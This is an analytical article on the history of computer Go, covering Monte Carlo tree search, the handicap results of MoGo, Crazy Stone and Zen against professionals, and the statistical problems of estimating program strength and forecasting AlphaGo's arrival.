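In the example, the program eventually tries White's one good answer, and White then wins most of the simulations. The program chooses that answer more and more often, and the score of Black's threat drops. When time for the move runs out, the program usually plays the move it has simulated most.

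The first step needs a rule for dividing simulations between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. The British history credits a 2006 paper by Kocsis and Szepesvári with the method, though a French team was working on something very similar. Their rule picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of simulations of that move, w is how many of them the side to play won, and N is the total number of simulations from the position. The constant c sets how strongly the program favours moves it has tried less.

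Suppose c is 1 and a program has run 100 simulations. Move A has won 48 out of 80, or 60%, and move B has won 10 out of 20, or 50%. A's value is 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84, and B's is 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the program tries B next, even though B has won less often. If B keeps winning half its simulations, then after 20 more its value falls to about 0.85, almost level with A's, and the program soon returns to A. If B had instead begun to win most of its simulations, the program would have kept trying it.

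Most simulations therefore go to the best lines of play. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) contrasts this with traditional chess search, which looks equally far ahead along every line. An MCTS program can look many moves ahead in an important fight and drop a bad move after a few tries.

Extra computing power now helped by allowing more simulations. These made the estimated winning rates more accurate and the tree larger, so that more of each simulated game consisted of chosen moves rather than random ones. Programmers could also divide the work among many processors because, as *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) points out, one random game does not depend on the result of another.

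Better simulations helped too. Crazy Stone, by the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom, was one of the first MCTS programs. At the 2006 Computer Olympiad, an annual tournament for game programs, it won the 9 by 9 event but only two of its ten games on the full board. Coulom then added patterns, small arrangements of stones that suggest a good or bad move. According to his description on Game AI Forum's *Crazy Stone* page, the patterns made the random games more realistic and let the program discard bad moves. In 2007 Crazy Stone won six of its seven full-board games and took second place.

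*Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) reports that programs were generally below 6 kyu in 2006 and had reached roughly 6 dan by 2015, a gain of at least eleven ranks in nine years.

### MoGo and the supercomputers

MoGo, built by a French team that included Sylvain Gelly and Olivier Teytaud, was the first of the new programs to beat a professional on the full board. Its first attempt failed when it lost a nine-stone game to Catalin Taranu, a Romanian 5p, in Paris in March 2008. According to computer-go.info, MoGo's 256-core cluster stopped working early in the game, and a four-core machine took over until the cluster recovered.

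On 7 August 2008, at the US Go Congress in Portland, MoGo beat Myungwan Kim 8p by 1.5 points with nine handicap stones. It ran on a borrowed European supercomputer. The American Go E-Journal (2008) reported 800 processors, while Wedd lists 800 nodes with four cores each, or 3,200 cores.

MoGo's headline win came in a one-hour game at nine stones, but Kim also played it in three much faster games that day. He won easily at nine stones and again at 11, then lost at 12 by 3.5 points. MoGo therefore needed a larger handicap to win a fast game than it did to win the long one. Kim was still impressed, and thought he would have found it difficult to win the long game even at eight stones.

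The journal also quoted David Doshay, who had suggested the match, as saying that programs had improved by nine stones in a year. Four days later the American Go E-Journal corrected this to "7 to 9 stones in the last few years".

MoGo did badly with fewer stones. In September, Kim beat it twice at seven. In the first game, MoGo tried to capture stones in a ladder, a chase across the board in which every move threatens capture. It continued from move 39 to move 73, although the ladder could not work because the stones had an extra liberty. Chou Chun-hsun (also known as Zhou Junxun), a Taiwanese 9p, played MoGo at seven stones the same month and knew by move 30 that he would win.

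In February 2009, MoGo ran on 640 cores of the Dutch supercomputer Huygens and won one of four seven-stone games against Chou. It lost both its seven-stone games against a 2-dan professional and won one of two six-stone games against a 1-dan professional. Its next seven-stone win against a professional was over Taranu in July 2010. From 2008 to 2011, it won two of its twelve seven-stone games against professionals.

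### Crazy Stone's games

On 4 September 2008, four weeks after MoGo's win, Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Kaori Aoba 4p with an eight-stone handicap, running on an ordinary eight-core PC. Chaslot, Hoock and colleagues (2008) called this a new record in their review of that year's matches.

Crazy Stone's result against Aoba was a handicap record, but Aoba's nominal rank was four steps below Kim's. At the EGF's 30 points per professional rank, that gap is worth 1.2 stones, slightly more than the difference between the two handicaps. The result was more remarkable for the hardware than for the handicap. If Wedd's figure for MoGo is right, Crazy Stone did about as well as MoGo with one four-hundredth of the cores.

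Crazy Stone played Aoba again in December, this time with seven stones, and won. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional with so few stones. Wedd lists the game on 14 December, and Coulom's page, *Crazy Stone Wins Second UEC Cup*, places it after a tournament in Tokyo on the 13th and 14th, though some pages date it to the 12th.

The table lists every full-board game against a human that Wedd records for Crazy Stone. Summaries of the program's results usually mention only the four handicap games it won against professionals in 2008, 2013 and 2014.

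| Date | Opponent | Handicap | Crazy Stone's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2008 | Kaori Aoba 4p | 8 stones | won |
| 14 December 2008 | Kaori Aoba 4p | 7 stones | won |
| 1 August 2012 | Catalin Taranu 5p | 4 stones | won one, lost one |
| 17 March 2013 | Bungo Taga, amateur, about 9 dan | even game | lost |
| 20 March 2013 | Yoshio Ishida 9p | 4 stones | won by 2.5 points |
| 21 March 2014 | Norimoto Yoda 9p | 4 stones | won by 2.5 points |
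| October 2014 | Franz-Josef Dickhut, amateur 6 dan | even games | won one, lost three |
| March 2015 | Masato Sakakibara, amateur, 7 dan online | even game | lost |
| 17 March 2015 | Cho Chikun 9p | 3 stones | lost |
| 5 June 2016 | Hajin Lee 3p | even game | lost |

The games with Taranu at the European Go Congress came almost four years later. By then the handicap was four stones, and each side won once. This split suggests that four stones was about right, although a reader who saw only the usual list of wins might conclude that Crazy Stone was clearly too strong for a professional at that handicap.

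The games with Ishida, Yoda and Cho belonged to the Densei-sen, an annual series that the Nihon Ki-in and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo agreed on in 2012. Each March, the university held a tournament for programs, the UEC Cup, and the two finalists then played a leading professional. The players had 30 minutes each and then 30 seconds a move, which is very short for a professional game.

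Ishida was 64 and a former holder of the Honinbo title. In his prime, his accurate counting and endgame play had earned him the nickname "The Computer". Linnan (2013) reported in *"Crazy Stone" Computer Go Program Defeats Ishida at Japanese UEC Cup* that Ishida thought the program might be a genius and admired its calmness and flexibility. He had beaten Zen, a Japanese program, at four stones the same day.

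The following year's result was almost identical. Crazy Stone beat Yoda at four stones by 2.5 points, and Yoda beat Zen. (The Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2014* (2014) names Crazy Stone as the opponent in both games, but the game records on *Densei matches* show that the second was against Zen.)

Yoda was further behind than the final score suggests. Müller (2014), in *Densei-sen, Chofu, Japan 2014*, notes that after move 203 Crazy Stone was 10 points ahead on the board, with three small moves left. It then lost 7 points by filling in its own territory, and White's half point of komi reduced the margin to 2.5. An MCTS program counts simulated wins regardless of margin, so when every move wins, it does not favor the moves that win by more. Kim had noticed the same behavior in MoGo, which gave up stones for safety once it was ahead. The margin in such a game is therefore a poor guide to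 how many handicap stones the program could have won without.

In March 2015 the organisers reduced Crazy Stone's handicap to three stones, and Cho Chikun, the long-time Honinbo, beat it by resignation after 185 moves. A report in the American Go E-Journal gives the loser as Zen, but Wedd and the game records give Crazy Stone. On the same day Cho lost to another program, DolBaram, which had a four-stone handicap.

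Crazy Stone's last listed game was in June 2016, when it lost an even game on the KGS server to Hajin Lee, a Korean 3-dan professional. Wedd doesn't list the hardware for any of Crazy Stone's games after 2008, so nobody can tell from the record how much of its progress from seven handicap stones to four came from larger machines.

### Zen from six stones to an even game

Zen, by the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima, played professionals far more often than Crazy Stone did. The table gives some of its main games.

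| Date | Opponent | Handicap | Zen's result | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | O Meien 9p | 7 stones | lost | Mac Pro, 8 cores |
| November 2010 | Kaori Aoba 4p | 6 stones | won | cluster of PCs |
| August 2011 | Kozo Hayashi 6p | 5 stones | won | 6 PCs, 26 cores |
| March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya 9p | 5 stones | won by 11 points | 4 PCs |
| March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya 9p | 4 stones | won by 20 points | 4 PCs |
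| November 2012 | Yongil Ha 5p | 4 stones | won | 30 cores |
| February 2016 | Atsushi Ida 8p | 4 stones | won | 20 cores |
| March 2016 | Koichi Kobayashi 9p | 3 stones | won by 4.5 points | not listed |
| June 2016 | Yoko Takemiya 6p | 2 stones | won | not listed |
| July 2016 | Cho Hye-yeon 9p | 2 stones | won | not listed |
| August 2016 | Chou Chun-hsun 9p | 2 stones | lost | server without graphics processors |
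| November 2016 | Cho Chikun 9p | even games | won one, lost two | 44 cores, 4 graphics processors |

Zen first won at six stones in July 2010, against Ping-Chiang Chou 4p. Its six-stone win over Aoba that November is more useful for measuring progress, because she had already played three handicap games against programs. She lost to Crazy Stone at eight and seven stones in 2008, then beat Zen at six in 2009 after it lost an important fight near the end. Over 27 months, the handicap at which a leading program could beat her fell from eight stones to six.

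Zen's four-stone win against Takemiya surprised many people, partly because Zen won by a larger margin than it had with five stones. Takemiya, one of the best-known players in Japan, said, "I had no idea that computer go had come this far." Zen's hardware was modest. The American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012) lists four ordinary PCs with 26 cores in total, though Wedd gives 22.

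The same report cautioned that Zen might not go on improving as steadily. It had won partly by avoiding fights and relying on its good judgement of the whole board. Four extra stones often give Black enough of a lead to play this way, but with fewer, Zen would have to take more risks.

In June 2013 Zen won a three-stone game in Toyama against Takuto Ooomote, and for a while it seemed that Zen no longer needed four stones to beat a professional. The British Go Association's history describes Ooomote as a top professional, but Wedd lists him only as a 9 dan on Tygem, an internet Go server, with no professional rank. If he was an amateur, as this suggests, the game is little evidence of how many stones Zen needed against professionals.

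### Three years at four stones

The next table combines the full-board games in Wedd's list in which MoGo, Crazy Stone or Zen played a professional. Each entry gives the programs' wins, then their losses. The table leaves out Kim's three fast games in Portland, games between teams, and events for which Wedd does not show which program played which game.

| Year | 9 stones | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Even |
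|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1–1 | 1–0 | 1–3 | | | | | | |
| 2009 | | | 1–8 | 1–3 | | | | | |
| 2010 | | | 1–0 | 2–0 | | | | | |
| 2011 | | | 0–1 | 1–1 | 1–0 | | | | |
| 2012 | | | | | 1–0 | 6–2 | | | |
| 2013 | | | | | | 1–1 | | | |
| 2014 | | | | | | 1–1 | | | |
| 2015 | | | | | 1–0 | 1–4 | 0–2 | | |
| 2016 | | | | | | 1–0 | 2–0 | 3–2 | 2–3 |

The handicap fell from nine stones to four between 2008 and 2012, more than one stone a year, and then stopped falling. From 2012 to 2015 the programs won both games at five stones, won nine and lost eight at four, and lost both at three.

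The pattern is partly due to the organisers' choice of handicaps. Both programs in the first two Densei-sen took four stones, whether or not they could have won with three. But the programs were not winning easily at four. They won six of eight games in 2012 and only three of nine in the next three years. The professionals may have been stronger in those later years, or have taken the games more seriously. According to the British history, they may not always have taken them seriously in 2012.

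Other results from these years also show little progress. The American Go E-Journal put Zen's KGS rank at 5 dan in March 2012 and at 5 or 6 dan in March 2015. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German amateur 6 dan, played even-game matches against Crazy Stone in 2014 and Zen in 2015. He won both 3–1, each time losing the first game by 1.5 points and winning the next three. At the end of 2014, *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* still described the best programs as very strong amateurs, not yet at professional level.

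DolBaram, the Korean program that had beaten Cho Chikun, did no better against a younger professional. In November 2015 it played three games against Lian Xiao, a Chinese 7p. The handicap went up by one stone after each loss and down by one after each win. DolBaram lost at four and five stones, then won at six.

Hardware does not explain the pause in any obvious way. Zen used 26 cores in 2011, 30 in late 2012 and 20 in February 2016, though newer cores are faster. In the notes to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, Wedd warns that the machines varied enormously, down to two-core laptops at one event in 2014. A graph of handicaps against years therefore reflects differences in hardware as well as improvements in the programs.

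In 2016 the handicap fell further in ten months than in the previous five years. DeepMind published the methods behind AlphaGo in January, and Zen then won with a handicap of four stones in February, three in March and two in June. In July Zen gave two stones to strong Taiwanese amateurs and won. In November it played Cho Chikun without a handicap and won one game out of three.

Chou Chun-hsun's games show the programs' progress against a single opponent. He won three of his four games against MoGo at seven stones in February 2009, and lost to Zen at four stones in June 2012. In July 2016 he lost to Zen at three stones but beat it at two, as he did again in August. Zen had therefore not quite reached two stones against him that summer, despite its wins over other professionals.

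Facebook's program DarkForest improved more slowly, losing three-stone games to Kobayashi in March 2016 and to the American professional Andy Liu 1p in August. But the organisers dropped the handicap for the fifth and last Densei-sen, in March 2017. The Japanese professional Ichiriki Ryo 7p lost even games to the two best programs from that year's UEC Cup, Tencent's FineArt and a new version of Zen.

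## From single games to an estimate of strength

Crazy Stone beat Kaori Aoba 4p with eight handicap stones in 2008 and Yoshio Ishida 9p with four in 2013. It took four fewer stones the second time, but Ishida held a higher rank, so the stone counts alone don't show how much the program had improved. Comparing the two games requires converting each result into an estimate of the program's rank. Nick Wedd's graph on computer-go.info plots such estimates for the leading programs from 1989 to 2017.

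### How Wedd's graph works

A game must meet five conditions. It must be public enough for Wedd to hear of it, involve a leading program, and be played on the full board. Wedd must also know the human's rank and the handicap, and the handicap must be below 18 stones.

The limit of 18 stones excludes some awkward results. By Wedd's arithmetic, HandTalk's 25-stone loss to Janice Kim 1p would put the program at about 19 kyu, but its 11-stone games four months later put it near 6 kyu. Leaving out Kim's game makes the graph tidier, but readers can't see from it how badly a leading program could sometimes play.

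Wedd then makes five assumptions to put all the games on one scale:

1. One stone means the same at every level of strength.
2. One amateur rank is worth one handicap stone.
3. One professional rank is worth a third of a stone.
4. A 1p is as strong as an amateur of 6⅓ dan, which makes a 9p equal to an amateur 9 dan.
5. A handicap of n stones is worth n − ½ stones.

If 1 dan counts as 1, 1 kyu as 0 and 2 kyu as −1, these assumptions give a simple formula:

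break-even level = human's level − (n − ½)

The break-even level is the strength at which a program would win half its games against a given opponent at a given handicap. HandTalk played three games in November 1997 against trainee professionals, whom Wedd treats as amateur 6 dans. At 11 stones, the break-even level was 6 − 10.5 = −4.5, halfway between 5 kyu and 6 kyu, which Wedd rounds to 6 kyu.

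A single result can't show a program's exact strength, so Wedd marks the levels that the result makes unlikely. When the program wins, a black ribbon covers every level from one stone below the break-even level to the bottom of the graph. The top of this ribbon is a lower bound on the program's strength. When the program loses, a white ribbon runs from one stone above the break-even level to the top of the graph, and its lower edge is an upper bound.

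HandTalk won two of its three games, so the graph has two black ribbons from 7 kyu down and one white ribbon from 5 kyu up, all at the end of 1997. The ribbons are partly transparent, so the two black ones together look darker. The reader sees a curve where the dark area below meets the white area above, climbing from year to year, though Wedd doesn't draw one through the results.

These bounds are soft. Wedd calls the levels inside a ribbon only "slightly improbable", which is about right, because a program one stone below the break-even level still wins 36% of its games if a stone is worth 100 Elo points, and 24% if it is worth 200.

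KataGo's point values support the fifth assumption well, and the second is the usual convention for amateur ranks. The first holds fairly well in points but not in winning chances, since a stone is worth more Elo between stronger players. The third and fourth are the weakest, because they rely on a professional's title as a measure of strength.

Wedd lists other weaknesses in the data besides the uneven hardware. The humans' ranks come from countries and internet servers whose scales differ considerably, but Wedd treats them all alike apart from the Korean ones. A "leading" program may also have been a rank or so weaker than the best of its day, so the graph can understate the strength of the best programs.

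### Crazy Stone on Wedd's scale

Aoba's level as a 4p is 6⅓ plus three steps of ⅓, or 7⅓. An eight-stone handicap is worth 7½ stones, so the break-even level of her first game is −0.2, or about 1 kyu. The table shows the same calculation for all of Crazy Stone's listed full-board games. The last column gives the levels that Wedd's ribbons do not rule out.

| Date | Opponent and handicap | Opponent's level | Break-even level | Result | Probable strength |
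|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | Aoba 4p, 8 stones | 7.3 | −0.2 | won | above −1.2 |
| December 2008 | Aoba 4p, 7 stones | 7.3 | 0.8 | won | above −0.2 |
| August 2012 | Taranu 5p, 4 stones | 7.7 | 4.2 | won one, lost one | 3.2 to 5.2 |
| March 2013 | Taga, about 9 dan, even | 9.0 | 9.0 | lost | below 10.0 |
| March 2013 | Ishida 9p, 4 stones | 9.0 | 5.5 | won | above 4.5 |
| March 2014 | Yoda 9p, 4 stones | 9.0 | 5.5 | won | above 4.5 |
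| October 2014 | Dickhut 6 dan, even | 6.0 | 6.0 | won one, lost three | 5.0 to 7.0 |
| March 2015 | Sakakibara 7 dan, even | 7.0 | 7.0 | lost | below 8.0 |
| March 2015 | Cho 9p, 3 stones | 9.0 | 6.5 | lost | below 7.5 |
| June 2016 | Lee 3p, even | 7.0 | 7.0 | lost | below 8.0 |

Between the first game with Aoba and the game with Ishida, the handicap fell by four stones, but the estimate rose by 5.7, from −0.2 to 5.5. The other 1.7 comes from the five professional ranks between the two opponents. By this estimate, Crazy Stone gained about one and a quarter ranks a year, compared with a little less than one based on the stone counts alone.

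The exact conversion between professional and amateur ranks has little effect on this rise. The EGF puts a 1p at 7 dan and spaces professional ranks 0.3 apart, which would make Aoba 7.9 and Ishida 9.4. Crazy Stone's estimates would then be 0.4 and 5.9, both about half a stone higher, and the rise would be 5.5. Whether Aoba and Ishida were typical of their ranks matters much more.

### When the opponent's rank is misleading

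Ishida was 64 when he lost to Crazy Stone, and his 9p rank reflects his earlier career. Ratings based on recent results show how much a professional's current strength can differ from his rank. In *Mamumamu0413's best rating site ever?*, ez4u introduced a Japanese site that rates professionals every month, and another forum member posted its March 2015 list. A lead of 1.0 on this list means a 75% chance of winning, and a lead of 2.0 means 90%. The table compares some of the programs' opponents with Iyama Yuta and Kyo Kagen.

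| Player | Rank | Level on Wedd's scale | Place in Japan | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iyama Yuta | 9p | 9.0 | 1st | 9.5 |
| Atsushi Ida | 8p | 8.7 | 11th | 8.4 |
| Kyo Kagen | 2p | 6.7 | 12th | 8.4 |
| Norimoto Yoda | 9p | 9.0 | 13th | 8.4 |
| Cho Chikun | 9p | 9.0 | 16th | 8.3 |
| Masaki Takemiya | 9p | 9.0 | 56th | 7.5 |
| Koichi Kobayashi | 9p | 9.0 | 59th | 7.5 |
| Yoshio Ishida | 9p | 9.0 | 64th | 7.5 |

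Kyo Kagen, a 17-year-old 2p, would have beaten Ishida in about 74% of even games, yet he is more than two stones weaker than Ishida on Wedd's scale. Iyama would have beaten Ishida about 90% of the time, although both count as 9.

After plotting the ratings by rank, ez4u called professional dan ranks meaningless as a measure of playing strength. Another member noticed that 5p seemed to be the weakest rank on average. The promotion rules help explain this. Any professional can rise slowly by collecting wins, but a strong young player who qualifies for one of the main title leagues jumps directly to 7p, so the middle ranks lose their best players early.

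Yoda's rating was 0.9 higher than Ishida's, which corresponds to about 170 Elo points, or roughly two-thirds of a stone between professionals. If Yoda counts as 9, Ishida should count as about 8.3, and Crazy Stone's win over him gives 4.8 instead of 5.5. This correction is approximate, because the list dates from two years after the game and Ishida may have been stronger in 2013. Crazy Stone's win over Yoda in 2014 is better evidence for 5.5.

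Takemiya and Kobayashi, who both lost to Zen, were also former champions in their sixties. A 9p higher on the list would have been a harder test at the same handicap. Aoba's rank could also be too high or too low, so the 5.7-stone rise could easily be off by a stone.

### How little one game shows

Even if every rank were exact, one game would be weak evidence of a program's strength. Suppose one program wins 50% of its games at a given handicap, and another is two stones weaker. If a stone is worth 100 Elo points, the weaker program is 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time. A win is therefore only about twice as likely for the stronger program. Someone who thought a program equally likely to have either strength should, after seeing it win once, still think there is about a one in three chance that it has the weaker one.

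At 200 Elo points a stone, the program two stones weaker is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. The stronger program is then 5.5 times as likely to win. Under the revised European formula, a stone is worth about 100 points near 1 dan and nearly 200 near 6 dan, so a win gives more information about a strong program's strength than about a weak one's.

| | 100 Elo a stone | 200 Elo a stone |
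|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning at the break-even level | 50% | 50% |
| One stone weaker | 36% | 24% |
| Two stones weaker | 24% | 9% |
| Games needed to detect a one-stone difference | 77 | 21 |

The last row comes from a standard calculation. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a program is one stone stronger than the break-even level or exactly at it. At 100 Elo points a stone, the stronger program wins 64% of its games instead of 50%. The tester accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of games needed is

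n = ((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.64 × 0.36)) / (0.64 − 0.5))²

which comes to about 77 with unrounded winning chances. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and represent the 5% risk and the 80% chance. In 77 games, the tester would expect 38 or 39 wins from a program at the break-even level and 49 from one a stone stronger, and would decide between them at about 46.

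The 18 four-stone games that MoGo, Crazy Stone and Zen played against professionals are fewer than a quarter of that number. The programs won six of eight games in 2012 and three of nine over the next three years. These results are consistent with a pause in progress, and there are too few games to show that the programs got worse. If the nine wins had fallen at random among those 17 games, 2012 would have had six or more of them about 11% of the time.

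Results from a single event sometimes contradict one another. At a conference in 2015, the program CGI took six stones against three Taiwanese professionals, beating Chou Chun-hsun 9p but losing to a 5p and a 1p, according to the game list on computer-go.info. By Wedd's method, the win means that CGI was probably above 2.5, but the loss to the 1p means it was probably below 1.8. At least one result was probably a fluke, or the ranks were misleading.

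A few points can also decide the colour of the ribbon a game adds to the graph. Crazy Stone's 2.5-point win over Yoda in 2014 counts as evidence of strength. Zen played Yoda at the same handicap and was a few points ahead until it made mistakes in the endgame. It resigned in a position that looked lost by about 1.5 points, according to Müller's blog, Computer Go Adventures. Zen's loss counts as evidence of weakness, although the two results were only four points apart, which is less than a third of a stone.

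Combining games gives a better estimate of strength, provided that the losses are included. Crazy Stone played 11 of its listed games between August 2012 and March 2015 and won four. If its strength stayed the same throughout, the best estimate is the level at which the Elo formula predicts four wins from those 11 games. That level is 5.3 dan if a stone equals 200 Elo points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 stones either way. If a stone equals 100 points, it is 4.9 dan, with a margin of about 2.2 stones.

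Rémi Coulom, Crazy Stone's author, ran into the same problem with human players when he published a world ranking of professionals in July 2015. A reader noticed that the player in 16th place had only three games in the database. Coulom said he would add a margin of error to each rating and order the players by the lower end of their range. With that rule, a player needs a longer record of good results to reach the top.

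### What a list of wins leaves out

On Wedd's graph, the usual list of Crazy Stone's wins would produce only black ribbons, which set lower bounds on its strength. A program as strong as AlphaGo would have been even more likely to win all those games, so the wins alone can't show how strong Crazy Stone was. The upper bounds come from its losses, such as the one to Cho with three stones and the three to Dickhut in even games.

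A list of record wins also makes progress look smoother than it was. A win at four stones is a new record only if no program has won with four or fewer before, so the handicaps on the list can only go down. The list leaves out losses at handicaps where a program had already won, though these were common. Zen beat Takemiya at four stones in 2012 and lost to Yoda at four in 2014, and only the first game would appear on the list.

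A program is more likely to set a record by luck if it makes repeated attempts. If a stone is worth 100 Elo points, a program two stones below the break-even level for a handicap wins 24% of its games at that handicap. In five games, it has a 75% chance of winning at least one, and people may remember only that win. MoGo's seven-stone win over Chou Chun-hsun in February 2009 is a likely example. MoGo won two of its 12 seven-stone games against professionals, a rate that would put it about 280 Elo points below the break-even level. That is 2.8 stones if a stone is worth 100 Elo points, or 1.4 if it is worth 200.

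The Ing prizes had a milder version of the same problem, since winning two games out of three by luck is harder than winning one. But a program one stone too weak, with a 36% chance of winning each game, still had a 30% chance of winning the match. If equally weak programs tried in three successive years, the chance that at least one would win the prize was 65%. After a prize was won, later matches used a smaller handicap, so nobody tested whether the next program could repeat the result.

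### The up-and-down procedure

A better test is an up-and-down procedure, in which the program takes one stone fewer after a win and one more after a loss. A handicap that is too large tends to shrink and one that is too small tends to grow, so the games cluster around the break-even handicap, where each result is most informative.

Statisticians developed the procedure in the 1940s for testing explosives. A tester dropped a weight on a sample, then dropped it on the next sample from lower down if the first exploded and from higher up if it didn't. The average height over many drops, with a small correction, estimated the height at which half the samples would explode. In Go, once the first few games have brought the handicap near the right level, its average similarly estimates the handicap at which each side would win half the games. The professional-amateur Honinbo match uses quarter-stone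 steps, and the GreenSpot test of 2026 used the same procedure.

DolBaram's match against Lian Xiao 7p in November 2015 is a short example. DolBaram, which had just won a tournament of nine programs in Beijing, lost at four and five stones and then won at six. Qu reported the following March, in *“中国版AlphaGo”相当于业余二段*, that the six-stone win was narrow. A fourth game would have gone back to five stones.

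The natural estimate is a break-even handicap between five and six stones, but an estimate from three games could be far off. The table gives the chance of this exact sequence, two losses and then a win, for different break-even handicaps.

| True break-even handicap | Chance at 100 Elo a stone | Chance at 200 Elo a stone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 stones | 14% | 11% |
| 5 stones | 20% | 29% |
| 6 stones | 24% | 35% |
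| 7 stones | 23% | 21% |
| 8 stones | 19% | 9% |

At 100 Elo points per stone, the sequence is almost as likely with a break-even handicap of eight stones as with five. At 200 points, the sequence favors the middle values more strongly but doesn't rule out four or eight. The match suggests that DolBaram needed more than four stones, but it is weaker evidence of how many more.

The result also appears to conflict with DolBaram's win over Cho Chikun at four stones eight months earlier. On Wedd's scale, the break-even level was 5.5 in the game with Cho and 4.8, 3.8 and 2.8 in the games with Lian, so DolBaram won the hardest of the four games and lost the next two hardest. But Lian's rank greatly understated his strength. Coulom's July 2015 list ranked him fifth in the world, 80 Elo points ahead of Iyama, who was well ahead of Cho on the Japanese list.

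Joining the two lists puts Lian about 320 Elo points above Cho, so he should win roughly six games against Cho for every loss. This estimate is rough because the lists use different games and dates. The gap is worth a little more than one stone between professionals. If Cho counts as 9, Lian should count as about 10, and his three games tested DolBaram at levels of about 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5. DolBaram lost the first two and won the third, which suggests a strength of around 5. Qu also describes the Beijing tournament's winner as an amateur 5 dan. At that strength, DolBaram would have needed only a little luck to win its game against Cho.

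### What a longer series would need

The main requirement is more games. Measuring the break-even handicap to within one stone either way, with 95% confidence, would take about 12 games if a stone is worth 200 Elo points, or 48 if it is worth 100, assuming every game is played at exactly that handicap. A real series would need a few more, because some games would be played at handicaps that are too large or too small. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many games.

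The organisers could also use half-stone steps, by adding or removing about 7 points of reverse komi. Smaller steps keep more of the games close to the break-even handicap, but take longer to reach it from a bad starting point. A series could begin with steps of two stones and reduce them after the first change from winning to losing. The organisers should announce the starting handicap, the steps and the number of games in advance. Otherwise they might stop after a famous win, or continue after a loss until the program gets one.

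Nothing else should change during the series. A new version of the program or a larger computer would change the break-even handicap partway through the test. Time limits matter too, as MoGo's games in Portland showed. If the aim is to track progress over several years, later programs should play under the same conditions and, where possible, against the same opponents.

Keeping the same human opponent creates another problem, because people learn. In Taiwan in February 2009, MoGo played short matches against professionals and strong amateurs on the small and full boards. Both sides won games in five of these matches, and Wedd notes that in all five the human lost the first game and won the rest. If the order of wins and losses were random, this would happen about one time in 64. Franz-Josef Dickhut also lost the first game and won the rest in his matches against Crazy Stone and Zen.

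Wedd suggests that the players in Taiwan may have learned from their first game or from talking to one another. Someone who keeps playing the same program can improve against it by nine stones or more, although Wedd thinks this became harder after 2008, because MCTS programs choose their moves partly at random and so repeat their mistakes less reliably. A long series against one professional would therefore show the handicap rising even if the program stayed the same. Having several professionals play only a few games each would reduce this effect. The organisers would then need current ratings to adjust for differences in the professionals' strength, since their ranks could be wrong by a stone or more.

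## AlphaGo and the break in the trend

A program first beat a professional in an even game in October 2015, and one of the best players in the world in March 2016. By then the record of handicap games went back 30 years. Forecasts of these wins based on that record could have been accurate or very poor, depending on which years the forecaster used.

### What people expected

In 1997, the year HandTalk won with 11 stones, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go (quoted in Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*). HandTalk was then about 13.5 stones below a 9p on Wedd's scale. Hut's prediction therefore implied a gain of about one stone every seven years, whereas programs had gained about seven stones in the previous six years.

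Rémi Coulom gave a much shorter estimate of "maybe ten years" in *Wired* in 2014. Crazy Stone had beaten Yoda with four stones that March, which put it about 3.5 stones below a 9p. Closing that gap in ten years would require gaining about a third of a stone a year, far slower than the progress from 2008 to 2012 but consistent with the pause that followed. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) also wrote that progress had slowed. They expected programs to match the best humans eventually, but didn't say when.

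In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also estimated about a decade, based on his observation that programs were gaining about one dan a year. At that rate, closing a gap of 3.5 stones would take three and a half years. A decade makes sense only if each professional dan counts as a full step, but a professional dan is worth about a third of a stone.

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first win, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described it as a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* (2016) repeated the claim. But in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) objected that nobody had surveyed experts properly and that some had expected the feat much sooner. In early 2015, Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved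 a form of two-player poker, predicted it would happen within five years. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was only one year too early.

### Extending the line

Crazy Stone's wins over Aoba in 2008 and Ishida in 2013 imply a gain of about 1.25 stones a year on Wedd's scale. The win over Ishida put the program at 5.5, and a 9p counts as 9. Gaining the remaining 3.5 stones at that rate would take 2.8 years, so the trend reaches 9 in January 2016. AlphaGo's match against the Korean 9p Lee Sedol began on 9 March 2016.

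Extrapolating from other parts of the same record gives very different dates, even though this forecast looks excellent. Each row of the table shows when a straight line through the start and end of a period would reach 9.

| Period | Change in level | Stones a year | Reaches 9 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goliath 1991 to HandTalk 1997 | −11.5 to −4.5 | 1.2 | 2009 |
| HandTalk 1997 to Crazy Stone 2008 | −4.5 to −0.2 | 0.4 | 2031 |
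| Crazy Stone 2008 to March 2013 | −0.2 to 5.5 | 1.25 | January 2016 |
| Crazy Stone 2008 to March 2014 | −0.2 to 5.5 | 1.0 | August 2017 |
| Zen, March 2012 to March 2015 | up 1 at most | 0.3 at most | 2025 or later |
| Goliath 1991 to Crazy Stone, March 2015 | −11.5 to 5.5 | 0.7 | 2020 |

The Zen row uses Zen's rank on KGS, which was 5 dan in 2012 and 5 or 6 dan in 2015. If the rank didn't rise, the line never reaches 9. The last two rows assume that the best programs were still at about 5.5 in March 2015, which fits Crazy Stone's results.

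The third and fourth rows differ by one game, Crazy Stone's 2014 win against Yoda. Crazy Stone had the same handicap in that game as it had against Ishida in 2013, so its estimated level was unchanged. Adding the game makes the forecast date 19 months later.

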